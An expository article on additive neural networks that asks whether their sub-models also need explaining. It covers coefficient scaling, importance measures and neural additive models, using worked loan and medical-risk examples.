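# Additive neural networks: whether their sub-models must be explained too

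## What an additive neural network is and what it would mean to explain one

An additive neural network computes its output as a weighted sum of the outputs of several smaller neural networks. Often each smaller network receives only some of the input variables. Researchers propose such models for healthcare, criminal justice and finance, where the law may require an explanation of how a prediction was made. Every prediction splits exactly into a few terms, one per smaller network, so a reader can see how much each term raised or lowered it. But each term is itself the output of a neural network, the usual example of a model that people cannot follow.

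### The general form

In symbols, the network computes

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\, f_k(x_{S_k})$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs and $b$ is a constant, the intercept. Each $f_k$ is one of the smaller networks, from here on a sub-model, and $S_k$ is the set of inputs that it may read. The number $\beta_k$ is its coefficient. Training sets the coefficients, and in the basic design they then stay the same for every input (some designs let them vary with it). The product $\beta_k f_k(x_{S_k})$ is the sub-model's contribution to a given prediction.

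The main design choice is $S_k$. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, use sub-models that each read a single input, so each traces a curve. Sub-models of two or three inputs can also represent interactions, which are joint effects that no sum of separate curves can reproduce. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, write the general case as a sum over all subsets of the inputs, and note that modellers commonly stop at pairs because the number of terms grows exponentially.

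At one extreme, every sub-model reads the whole input. A weighted average of several complete networks has this form. In a sense, so does almost any ordinary deep network whose last layer is linear, because its output is an intercept plus a weighted sum of hidden units, each a function of the whole input. (The hidden units share their lower layers, which separate sub-models would not.) An additive form therefore cannot be enough to make a model interpretable, or nearly every network would be interpretable. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that building explicit contributions into a network does not make those contributions meaningful, since without further constraints the intermediate values may encode spurious correlations or depend on many inputs at once.

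The sum $f(x)$ is a score, and a link function $g$ connects it to the quantity the model predicts: $g(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]) = f(x)$. For a price or a temperature, $g$ can leave the number unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual choice is the logit, whose inverse $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any score into a probability. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) calls the result a logistic additive model, and ordinary logistic regression is the special case in which every $f_i(x_i)$ is $x_i$. Bassan and colleagues, who study hard classifications, instead use a step function, which returns 1 when the score is zero or more and 0 otherwise. In all of these cases, the contributions add up in the score but not in the probability.

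The design comes from statistics. Linear regression gives each input one number, and generalized linear models kept that linear score while adding the link function. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced the linear score with a sum of smooth functions, one per input. They left the form of the functions open and estimated them from the data with a scatterplot smoother, inside an iterative procedure called local scoring. Backfitting takes one input at a time and fits its curve to whatever the other curves leave unexplained. In the 1990s statisticians tried small neural networks in place of the smoothers, and boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) came later. Deep learning researchers became more interested after Agarwal, Frosst and colleagues (2020) introduced neural additive models, with one network per input.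 The standard argument that such models are interpretable stayed the same as the components changed. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) still argues that the individual functions might be complex, but the additive structure lets anyone plot each variable's effect, which makes the model inherently interpretable.

### One loan application, and four things to show

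Suppose a lender predicts repayment from three inputs, with one sub-model for each and an intercept of 0.5. The numbers are invented.

| Input | Value | Coefficient | Sub-model output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | 48,000 dollars | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| Debt as a share of income | 35% | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Late payments | 2 | 0.6 | −1.5 | −0.9 |

The score is 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.2. The logistic function converts this to a 45% probability of repayment, and the lender refuses the loan under the step rule.

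If the applicant instead had a clean record, and the late-payment sub-model returned 0.5 for it, the contribution would move from −0.9 to +0.3, the score would rise by 1.2, and the probability would rise to 73%. For a much richer applicant, whose income contributes 3.0 instead of 0.8, the same change of record would also add 1.2 to the score, but the probability would rise only from 88% to 96%. The link function causes this difference in probability, and a reader who sees only the contributions will miss it.

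What could the lender put in front of someone who asks for an explanation?

- The coefficients: 0.8, 1.5 and 0.6, the same for every applicant. Debt has the largest coefficient, yet late payments moved this score the most.
- The contributions: +0.8, −0.6 and −0.9. They account for this score exactly, and they hold for this applicant only.
- The shape of each sub-model, that is, its output over the whole range of its input. Say that the late-payment curve sits at 0.5 for zero or one late payment, drops to −1.5 at two and stays there. The curve then reveals that a single late payment costs nothing, which neither the coefficient nor the contribution could have shown.
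- The weights inside each sub-model. With two hidden layers of 16 units, each sub-model has 321 of them (counting biases), so the three together have 963.

A recent definition helps to show how much the contributions can do. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that the quantities in an explanation take part in the model's own computation, and that they predict, before anyone runs the test, how the output will change under an intervention. Contributions pass the first requirement automatically. On the second, the result depends on the intervention. Delete the late-payment sub-model and the score rises by exactly 0.9, as its contribution predicts. Change two late payments to none and the score rises by 1.2, a figure that nobody could have worked out from −0.9. That prediction needs the curve. (The definition also asks that training support the intervention, so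 deletion would not count for a network that always had all its sub-models during training.)

### Is an additive model its own explanation?

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model as intrinsically interpretable when its explanation is inseparable from its computation, and it names generalized additive models among the historical examples. The best-known argument for this kind of interpretability is in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which criticizes post-hoc explanations, where a second model imitates a black box after training. Rudin argues that the imitation cannot be perfect, because then the original would be unnecessary. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, so one cannot trust the explanation or the black box.

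A model fitted to approximate another can closely match its predictions and still misrepresent how it makes them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting re-arrest, and found that the linear model depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. A model with a constrained form avoids this problem because its explanation is faithful to what it computes, and Rudin lists additivity among the useful constraints. Rudin also disputes that accuracy must suffer when the data are structured and the inputs meaningful. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset.

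For additive neural networks, the point about faithfulness is correct for the sum. The +0.8 for income is the number the network added, not an estimate of what income did. But Rudin also defines one kind of black box as a function too complicated for any human to understand, and puts deep networks in that class. A sub-model can belong there too. When a sub-model has only one input, a plot shows the whole function and leaves little to approximate. But if it has twenty, anyone who wants to know why it returned −1.5 will probably use a post-hoc method, and Rudin's objections then apply to the sub-model instead of the whole network.

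Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, reject the label "intrinsically interpretable". They argue that an explanation always combines evidence, which is objective information taken from the model, with an interpretation, which is a hypothesis about the role that evidence plays. A plausible interpretation can be wrong. Researchers commonly took attention weights, the numbers many language models use to weight the words of a text, as measures of importance, but later experiments disproved this. In linear regression, the evidence is the coefficients, and the interpretation is that a larger coefficient means a larger contribution when the inputs are normalised. Rizzo and colleagues have no doubt that this interpretation is faithful, but they still call the label "intrinsically interpretable" inaccurate and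 often misleading, because a person without training may not understand the coefficients.

Given how much they concede, this looks like a dispute about a word in the case of linear regression. Their framework matters more for additive neural networks because it considers how much of the model a piece of evidence covers. For attention, they suggest dividing the number of parameters in the attention layer by the number in the whole model. A linear model of the three loan inputs has only four parameters, which are the three coefficients and the intercept. The loan network has 967, and the same four numbers make up 0.4% of them. Parameter count is a crude measure of understanding, but it shows that the comparison with regression fails because the coefficients are only the last step of an additive neural network, not the whole model.

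### Standards for the parts

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three notions of transparency that people tend to run together.

Simulatability is the strictest. It requires that a person can take in the entire model at once and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The loan network fails because its sub-models require 864 multiplications. Someone with printouts of the three curves could get the network's answer in a minute by reading off three values, multiplying and adding, but they wouldn't be performing the network's own calculation.

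Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. This excludes models with anonymous or highly engineered inputs. If "late payments" were renamed "feature 17", the curve would look the same, but nobody could say what it meant. Lipton identifies decomposability with the "intelligibility" that earlier work had claimed for additive models, so it is the natural standard here. Whether an additive neural network meets it depends on what counts as a calculation. If every weight counts, the network almost certainly fails, because each of its 963 weights would need an intuitive meaning. But if each sub-model counts as one calculation, an explanation like "the second late payment lowers the score by 1.2 points" may be enough. Lipton adds that intuitive parameters can still be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive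 or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age or immunodeficiency.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Deep learning has no such guarantee, so an additive model loses it when its curves are neural networks.

Lipton did not think any family of models is intrinsically interpretable. A large enough linear model or deep enough decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

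In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) try to turn such intuitions into a test. They require a complete explanation to include a verifiable claim about every part of a model and another about how the parts combine. A reader who knows that one part computes a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure still does not know whether the model adds or multiplies the two.

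Ordinary dense networks are hard to explain because they have no obvious parts. Merry and colleagues calculate that a network with 4 inputs and two hidden layers of 16 units has 336 connections, and so about $10^{101}$ subsets of connections that might contain a meaningful part. An additive network has clearly defined parts, which are combined by addition. This advantage shrinks as the number of parts grows. They observe that "everything adds up" is true of a regression with 10,000 variables but explains nothing.

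The parts must still be explained. Merry and colleagues apply their test to PREDICT, a model of heart-disease risk used in New Zealand clinics. In that model, a part may need only one sentence, such as that each extra year of age raises the risk by 7–8%. A neural sub-model needs more than a sentence of that kind, but their test does not seem to require anyone to examine its inner workings. Their example of an acceptable claim is that a part "creates a U-shaped risk curve over the age variable". Acceptable evidence includes feeding in sample inputs and recording the outputs. They consider this weaker than a mathematical derivation, because sampling shows only that a claim fits the observed behaviour, and an unusual input might contradict it.

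### Behavioural and mechanistic explanations of a sub-model

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines behavioural interpretability as the study of a model through input–output pairs from a finite test set, with the model treated as a black box. Mechanistic interpretability examines the activations and parameters to find out how the model computes its output. Similarly, a behavioural explanation of a single sub-model describes which output it gives for which input, while a mechanistic explanation describes how its internal weights compute that output.

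The behavioural explanation for late payments is the curve, which is 0.5 up to one late payment and −1.5 from two onwards. A mechanistic explanation might be that one group of hidden units switches on above one late payment and lowers the output by 2 for each further one, while another group switches on above two and raises it by 2 for each further one. Above two late payments the effects cancel, so the curve is flat. Quite different weights could produce the same curve, so the behavioural explanation does not determine the mechanistic one.

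Papers differ on how sharply to separate mechanistic from behavioural explanation. *Mechanistic?* (2024) sets out a narrow definition under which mechanistic work must find causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations. This excludes tests on input–output pairs, so a plotted curve would not count, however complete. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the broader notion from philosophy of science, in which a mechanistic explanation identifies the component parts, their causal interactions and the organisation that produces the phenomenon. By that standard, the sum is already a mechanistic explanation of the whole network at a coarse level. The sub-models are the parts, addition is the organisation, and each curve describes the behaviour of one part. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the opposition between mechanistic and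 behavioural approaches "at best, misleading". Additive networks illustrate this well, because the same curve is part of the mechanism when explaining the whole network but only describes behaviour when explaining the sub-model that produces it.

Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic analysis is most necessary for verifying that a capability is absent, for guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs, and for finding intentions that don't show in the outputs. They have large language models in mind, where a test set covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A sub-model that reads one number within a known range is much easier to test. Its outputs at a thousand evenly spaced values describe it well unless it has very narrow spikes, whereas an equally fine grid over three inputs needs a billion points. Barez and colleagues also say that mechanistic analysis is resource-intensive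 and often incomplete, and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. A demand for the mechanism of every sub-model therefore needs a reason.

The question is whether the sum explains the model and, if not, whether the sub-models need a behavioural or a mechanistic explanation. The answer probably differs between a sub-model that takes a person's age as input and one that takes a whole medical record. Zhang and colleagues argue for restraint in claiming interpretability even for models made entirely of one-input curves, which are the models the sum is most likely to explain.

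## What the coefficients say by themselves

In a linear model, a coefficient multiplies a quantity that the reader already knows. If a model of house prices has a coefficient of 3,000 dollars per square metre of floor area, an extra square metre adds 3,000 dollars to the predicted price, for a small flat and a large house alike. In an additive neural network, the coefficient multiplies the output of a sub-model instead. Changing the input from $x$ to $x'$ then changes the score by

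$$\beta\,\bigl(f(x') - f(x)\bigr)$$

and $\beta$ is little use without the two values of $f$. Income has a coefficient of 0.8 in the loan network. An applicant cannot conclude that a higher income raises the score, because the income sub-model might fall as income rises, or climb up to 60,000 dollars and then flatten. The 0.8 only converts the sub-model's output into points of score, and that output has no unit that anyone outside the network uses.

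### The scaling problem

Even the size of the coefficient is arbitrary. For any number $c$ other than zero,

$$\beta\, f(x) = (c\beta)\cdot\frac{f(x)}{c}$$

A neural network can make this exchange exactly. The last layer of a sub-model usually computes a weighted sum of hidden units plus a bias, so dividing those weights and the bias by $c$ divides the output by $c$ at every input. The old and new networks give the same score to every possible applicant, so they fit any training data equally well. If $c = 10$ for the late-payment sub-model, its coefficient goes from 0.6 to 6, its output for two late payments goes from −1.5 to −0.15, and the contribution stays at −0.9. Late payments now have the largest coefficient instead of the smallest, although the model's decisions are the same. If $c = -1$, the coefficient changes sign.

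Ranking sub-models by their coefficients can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose one sub-model has a coefficient of 2 and outputs between −0.1 and 0.1, while another has a coefficient of 0.5 and outputs between −3 and 3. The first moves the score by at most 0.2 in either direction. The second moves it by up to 1.5, which is 7.5 times as much, even though its coefficient is a quarter as large.

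Designers of these networks know about the problem. Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, gave each sub-model a coefficient and stated that these coefficients are not identifiable, meaning that the data cannot determine them. They kept the coefficients because an $\ell_1$ penalty, which adds a multiple of the coefficients' absolute values to the training loss, helps to decide how many sub-models the network needs. But unless something limits the size of the sub-models, training can reduce this penalty by inflating them instead of removing any. With $c = 0.01$, for example, a coefficient of 2 becomes 0.02 and its penalty falls to a hundredth, while the predictions stay the same. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, made the lack of identifiability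 one of their main objections to the earlier design.

Many additive networks have no explicit coefficients. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) describes its model as a linear combination of networks, but in its formula each network has a coefficient of 1. This doesn't restrict the model, because each network's last layer can absorb any other coefficient.

Coefficients return when the same sub-models serve several outputs. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) computes the score of class $l$ as $b_l + \sum_i w_{li} f_i(x_i)$, so all classes share the curve $f_i$ but weight it differently. The ratios between a curve's coefficients carry some information, because rescaling the curve doesn't change them. Dividing $f_i$ by $c$ multiplies its coefficient for every class by $c$. If a curve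 has coefficient 2 for one class and −1 for another, then whenever it raises the first score it lowers the second by half as much. If a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, only the differences between a curve's coefficients matter, because adding the same number to all of them changes no probability. In the multitask version of neural additive models, Agarwal and colleagues give each input several sub-models and learn a weighted sum of them for each task. They plot the sum, so nobody has to examine the individual sub-models or their weights.

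### What a normalised coefficient measures

Yang and colleagues fix this by forcing every sub-model to have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1 over the training data, which leaves only $c = 1$ and $c = -1$. This also makes $|\beta|$ the standard deviation of the contribution across the training data, because the contribution's variance is $\beta^2$ times the variance of $f$, which is now 1.

If the outputs of the two sub-models in the example are spread evenly over their ranges, their standard deviations are 0.058 and 1.73, and the normalised coefficients are 0.12 and 0.87 instead of 2 and 0.5. Yang and colleagues also define an importance ratio, $|\beta_j| / \sum_k |\beta_k|$, which is 12% for the first sub-model and 88% for the second.

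A normalised coefficient measures only the size of an effect. For example, three sub-models whose inputs take all values between −1 and 1 equally often could be a rising line, $\sqrt{3}\,x$; a U-shaped curve, $\sqrt{5}\,(3x^2-1)/2$; and a threshold, which is −1 below zero and +1 from zero upwards. All three have mean 0 and mean square 1, and each gets a coefficient of 1.

| Input | Rising line | U-shaped curve | Threshold |
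|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.73 | 2.24 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.28 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.12 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | −0.28 | +1 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 2.24 | +1 |

The line, the threshold and the U-shaped curve have the same coefficient, but the same change in input affects their contributions differently. Moving the input from −1 to 0 raises the contribution by 1.73 for the line and by 2 for the threshold, but lowers it by 3.35 for the U-shaped curve. Moving it from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.87 for the line, 2.52 for the U-shaped curve and nothing for the threshold. The coefficient's sign doesn't show the direction of the effect either. Yang and colleagues call the normalised coefficient a signed scale, but flipping the signs of the coefficient and the sub-model together still satisfies both constraints, and a U-shaped curve falls and then rises.

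Real models contain both kinds of curve. In a neural additive model of deaths in intensive care, Agarwal and colleagues found that predicted risk rises steadily as kidney function worsens, but is lowest when systolic blood pressure is near 120 and higher on both sides. If these two inputs had equal coefficients, a doctor who saw only the coefficients could not tell which input has a safe middle range.

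### Importance measures

Where a network has no explicit coefficients, modellers measure the size of an effect from the contributions themselves. Rescaling cannot affect such a measure, because it leaves each contribution unchanged. Zhang and colleagues describe two versions. They credit the first, the mean absolute deviation, to the neural additive models paper:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f_i(x_{n,i}) - \bar f_i\bigr|$$

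Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $\bar f_i$ is the sub-model's average output over them. The other is the variance, which Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020) use in *GAMI-Net* for a network with sub-models of one and two inputs. They divide each variance by the total, so the shares add up to 100%. The result resembles a Sobol index, a standard way to divide a function's variance among its inputs. But they describe Sobol indices as assuming independent and uniformly distributed inputs, whereas GAMI-Net takes the inputs as they occur in the data.

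The choice of measure changes the numbers. Vaughan and colleagues tested their network on a toy problem whose output is the sum of a linear, a quadratic and a cubic curve, each with weight 1. Each input is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and each curve's output stays within that range. The curves' shares of the total, calculated from the formulas, are:

| Measure | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
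|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Mean absolute deviation | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| Standard deviation | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| Variance | 49% | 30% | 21% |

The linear curve ranks first because its output is more often far from its average. Variance squares these distances, which widens the gaps between sub-models. For the earlier pair of sub-models, the larger share grows from 88% to 98%.

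All of these measures also depend on who is in the data. The late-payment sub-model contributes +0.3 for up to one late payment and −0.9 for two or more. The variance of this contribution is 0.36 if half of all applicants have two or more late payments, but 0.014, about 25 times smaller, if only one in a hundred does. The curve is the same in both cases, and having two late payments rather than one still lowers an applicant's score by 1.2 points. A low importance is therefore poor evidence that a sub-model hardly matters to a particular person.

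Importance is still useful for deciding where to look first. When Yang and colleagues trained GAMI-Net to predict hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had the highest importance, at 39.2%. The two rush-hour peaks, around 8 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon, appear only in the curve for that feature.

### When the coefficient is zero

A sub-model whose coefficient is exactly zero does not need to be explained. It contributes zero for every input, whatever it computes, and rescaling cannot change the coefficient, since $c \times 0 = 0$. The toy problem of Vaughan and colleagues had two further inputs that did not affect the output. Three of the network's five sub-models learned the three curves, and the penalty set the coefficients of the other two to zero.

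But removing a sub-model does not always remove an input. In that design, each sub-model takes a weighted combination of inputs, so another sub-model may still use the same input. GAMI-Net can drop an input's own curve but keep the input in a pair. Even an input that is removed completely may still be related to the outcome, because the model can use correlated inputs instead.

A zero coefficient often comes from a rule that the modeller chose. Yang and colleagues report that their training shrinks small coefficients but doesn't bring them exactly to zero, so they rank the sub-models by importance ratio and keep the top ones until these account for more than 95% or 99% of the total. They then set the remaining coefficients to zero and retrain what is left. This can remove a sub-model that matters to a few people. Suppose the contributions of income and debt have standard deviations of 1.5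 and 1.0, and one applicant in a hundred has two or more late payments. If the late-payments sub-model moves those applicants' scores by 1.2 points, its importance ratio is 4.6%, so it is deleted under the 95% rule but kept under the 99% rule.

GAMI-Net instead uses accuracy to decide which sub-models to keep. It starts with the intercept alone, adds sub-models in order of variance, and keeps the smallest set that predicts held-out data almost as well as the best set. In a simulation by Yang and colleagues with 100 inputs, only six of which affected the output, this method kept the curves for those six inputs and the two correct pairs. Kishimoto and colleagues fix the number of sub-models in advance and let each one learn which input to use, without relying on small coefficients. Each sub-model first receives a mixture of inputs, which training gradually narrows to one. An input that no sub-model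 selects is absent from the finished network.

A modeller can also set a coefficient to zero by hand. Agarwal and colleagues trained a model on the Broward County re-arrest data behind the COMPAS dispute, and its curve for race assigned Black defendants a higher risk than white or Asian defendants. They suggest deleting that curve after training. Because they centre every curve on zero, deleting one does not shift the average score. They prefer this to training without race, because the bias would then probably spread to correlated inputs. However, they say deleting the curve only partly corrects the bias and makes the model less accurate.

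### Quasi-explainable weights

Some researchers doubt that weights explain even an ordinary linear model. *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) calls an explanation a quasi-explanation if it uses terms foreign to the field of application, such as weights or hidden layers. The paper argues that a weighted sum of unlike inputs is foreign in this sense, because blood pressure plus temperature is not a medical quantity.

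They also argue that the size of a coefficient depends on the units. When a line separates two classes of objects by length and weight, changing the unit of length from decimetres to metres makes length, rather than weight, look more important, although the data are the same. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, give a medical example, a rule that predicts cancer when 0.3 times the tumour's size in square millimetres, plus 0.4 times a measure of its shape, plus 0.5 times its percentage growth, exceeds 10. If size is measured in square centimetres, its coefficient becomes 30, changing from the smallest of the three to the largest. They extend the criticism to generalized additive models, saying that people equate the interpretability of these models with simplicity.

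The argument from units is the same scaling problem, except that it rescales a known input instead of a learned function. It holds against ranking inputs by their coefficients, but it is weaker against reading a coefficient as a rate. "0.3 per square millimetre" and "30 per square centimetre" are the same statement, and both correctly predict that another 10 square millimetres adds 3 points. Readers of a linear model can avoid the problem by checking the input's unit. The output of a neural sub-model has no unit to check, so the criticism is stronger against additive neural networks than against the linear models it was aimed at.

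The argument from sums seems less convincing. Each coefficient in a linear model converts its input, such as blood pressure or temperature, into points of score, so the model adds quantities in the same unit. A doctor may still reasonably ask what a point represents.

Rizzo and colleagues require the inputs to be normalised, which stops the coefficients from depending on units. Huber and colleagues are sceptical of statistical remedies for unequal scales, such as t-statistics, because they require assumptions that are hard to justify for the data at hand. They add that correlation between inputs makes the coefficients confusing even on a common scale.

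Kovalerchuk and colleagues prefer a set of logical rules. They replace the separating line with a staircase, and each step becomes a rule of the form "if the length is between these limits and the weight between those, the object is in class 1". The rules use real units, but there may be very many of them. The importance of the inputs is still difficult to compare, as one of their examples shows. A step is 10 metres long and 50 kilograms high. If an expert treats differences below 2 metres and 5 kilograms as negligible, the step spans 5 units of length and 10 of weight. If the limit for weight is 25 kilograms instead, it spans 5 and 2, and the order reverses. Comparing unlike inputs seems to require somebody to choose a common scale, whichever kind of model is used.

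### Sub-models with a readable output

A coefficient becomes much more informative if it multiplies a number that people can read. Dervovic, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Log Odds*, build credit models this way. They divide the inputs into named groups called subscales, train one model on each group to estimate the risk of default from that group alone, and average the estimates:

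$$r(x) = \sum_{S} w_S\, r_S(x), \qquad w_S \ge 0, \quad \sum_S w_S = 1$$

Each $r_S(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. Rescaling is no longer harmless, because each sub-model has to estimate the risk by itself before any weights exist. Halving its output would make the estimate wrong.

Suppose that an applicant's credit history has a weight of 0.5 and a risk of 80%, current debts have a weight of 0.3 and a risk of 40%, and employment has a weight of 0.2 and a risk of 10%. The contributions are 40, 12 and 2 percentage points, so the overall risk is 54%. If the credit-history risk fell to 30%, the overall risk would fall by 25 points, and a 50-point fall in credit-history risk would have the same effect for any other applicant. The weight of 0.2 also means that no change in employment can move anyone's overall risk by more than 20 points.

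The earlier two-layer additive risk model feeds similar group scores into a logistic regression with non-negative coefficients. Those coefficients also have a fixed scale, but they act on the score inside the logistic function. As in the loan example, the same change in a group's risk can therefore change two applicants' probabilities by different amounts, which doesn't happen when the model averages the risks directly.

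The simpler combination lost little accuracy. Dervovic and colleagues compared the models on 24 credit and bankruptcy datasets, 13 of which were slices of a single lender's data. They measured accuracy as the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both used the same kind of sub-model, the averaged version and the two-layer model did not differ significantly in accuracy. An average of boosted-tree models, one per group, scored about 0.005 below a single boosted-tree model that used all the inputs. None of the sub-models was a neural network, but the design works with any model whose output lies between 0 and 1.

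The weights need careful reading even so. They start out equal. For each training example, the algorithm multiplies a group's weight by a factor that shrinks as that group's prediction error grows, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. With $G$ groups, and $\bar L_S$ as a group's average loss, the final weights satisfy

$$w_S \propto \exp\bigl(-8\,(\ln G)\,\bar L_S\bigr)$$

With three groups, an average loss that is lower by 0.1 makes a weight 2.4 times as large. The weight therefore measures how well a group predicts alone. Two groups that contain the same information can both receive high weights, even if the model could do without either one.

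A group's name also describes only its inputs, not what the sub-model does with them. One group described by Dervovic and colleagues contains 24 counts of the same type of event, over the past 1 to 24 hours. US law requires lenders to give up to four reasons for a negative credit decision, and a contribution of 40 points from credit history could supply one of them. An applicant who wants to know which part of that history raised the risk needs an explanation of the sub-model.

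## Sub-models that read one input

A sub-model with a single input should be the easiest kind to explain, because one plot can show everything it does. Neural additive models consist entirely of such sub-models. If their curves leave something important unexplained, sub-models with more inputs will probably be harder to explain.

### How a neural additive model works

Agarwal and colleagues gave each input its own network, in one of two forms. The first has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 ReLU units, with 6,401 weights and biases. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its weighted input is negative and otherwise passes it on unchanged. The second has a single hidden layer of 1,024 "exp-centered" (ExU) units, which they designed for curves with sharp jumps.

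All the networks train together, whereas backfitting would fit one curve at a time. For each batch of examples, the training program adds up the networks' outputs, compares the resulting predictions with the correct answers, and uses backpropagation to adjust every network's weights. An earlier design from 1999, the generalized additive neural network, needed a person to look at plots and decide whether to give each network another hidden unit, so the networks stayed very small.

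An ExU unit computes

$$h(x) = \phi\bigl(e^{w}(x-b)\bigr)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\phi$ is the activation function. A sharp jump requires a steep slope, and the exponential makes steep slopes easy to reach. The slope is about 55 when $w = 4$ and about 148 when $w = 5$, whereas the weight of an ordinary unit would itself have to grow from 55 to 148. Agarwal and colleagues also cap the unit's output, usually at 1. With $w = 4$, the output then climbs from 0 to 1 over a stretch only 0.018 wide and is flat everywhere else, so the unit can add a jump in one place without tilting the rest of the curve.

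One test compared ReLU and ExU units on random data. Each of 100 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1 was given a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, which was used to draw 100 yes-or-no labels. After 10,000 passes through the data, a network of 1,024 ReLU units had learned a fairly smooth curve, while the ExU network followed the jumps in probability between neighboring inputs much more closely. The test measures only the ability to fit jumps, because the data contain no pattern to generalize. The ReLU networks struggled only when trained on small batches, and not when each training step used the full dataset.

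Units that can fit noise need strong regularisation. Dropout switches off random hidden units during training, and weight decay penalises large weights. A penalty on the sub-models' squared outputs keeps each curve near zero unless the data support an effect. Feature dropout switches off whole sub-models at random, which tends to spread an effect across correlated inputs.

The final model is an ensemble. For each test, Agarwal and colleagues trained 20 models on different splits of the training data and combined them. If an ensemble averages scores, it is still additive, and its curve for age is simply the average of the twenty age curves. (Averaging probabilities would break this, because of the link function.)

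Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another changes no prediction, so centring then shifts every curve until its average over the training data is zero and adds the curve's original average to the intercept. In the loan example, late payments contribute +0.3 or −0.9. If each value applies to half of the applicants, the average is −0.3, so the centred values are +0.6 and −0.6 and the intercept drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The two values are still 1.2 apart, but each now shows how far an applicant's contribution is from the average.

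Finally, they plot each curve. Faint lines, one for each model in the ensemble, show where the models agree, and shaded bars behind them show how much training data there was at each value.

### Accuracy, and what happened to the ExU units

Agarwal and colleagues compared their models with several others, including the explainable boosting machine, which builds each curve from boosted trees, and XGBoost, whose boosted trees can combine all the inputs. They report AUC, which is 1 for a perfect model, for the two yes-or-no tasks and root mean squared error for the other two.

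| Model | Deaths in intensive care (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | House prices (error) | Credit scores (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| Ordinary deep network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |

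The neural additive model was about as accurate as the boosting machine on all four tasks. The ordinary network's error on house prices was 12% lower, probably because it could use interactions.

ExU units had mixed results in the original experiments and did worse than ReLU in later work. In the original experiments, the best models for house prices and credit scores used ReLU. On the intensive care data, both kinds of unit reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of about 0.829, and only the fraud data favoured ExU, by 0.980 to 0.974. *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues, 2023) tested both on a newer intensive care dataset, MIMIC-III. The ExU version had an AUC of 77.6%, against 78.9% for three ReLU layers and 79.0% for a single ReLU layer. Citing this work, Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard ReLU appears to perform better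 in practice.

*Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (2022) offers a possible reason why ExU units do worse, a proof that they cannot learn from negative inputs when used with ReLU activation. Because $e^w$ is always positive, a negative input gives zero output and zero gradient. However, the proof leaves out $b$. With $b$ included, a unit is inactive only to the left of its own $b$, and other units can cover that region. The cap on a unit's output may be a bigger problem. A unit with $w = 4$ can adjust its own $w$ and $b$ only from examples that fall in a window 0.018 wide. If the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, this is about 9 examples in a batch of 1,024.

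*Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) still uses ExU units for curves with fine local structure, but with smooth activation functions instead of the cap.

### Why a curve can replace the weights

Agarwal and colleagues call their plots an exact description of how the model computes a prediction, and compare each sub-model to a lookup table. Suppose two sub-models for age have completely different weights but give the same output for every age from 18 to 100. Swapping one for the other changes no prediction for anyone in that range, whatever their other inputs are. So once a reader knows the curve, the weights add no information about the predictions.

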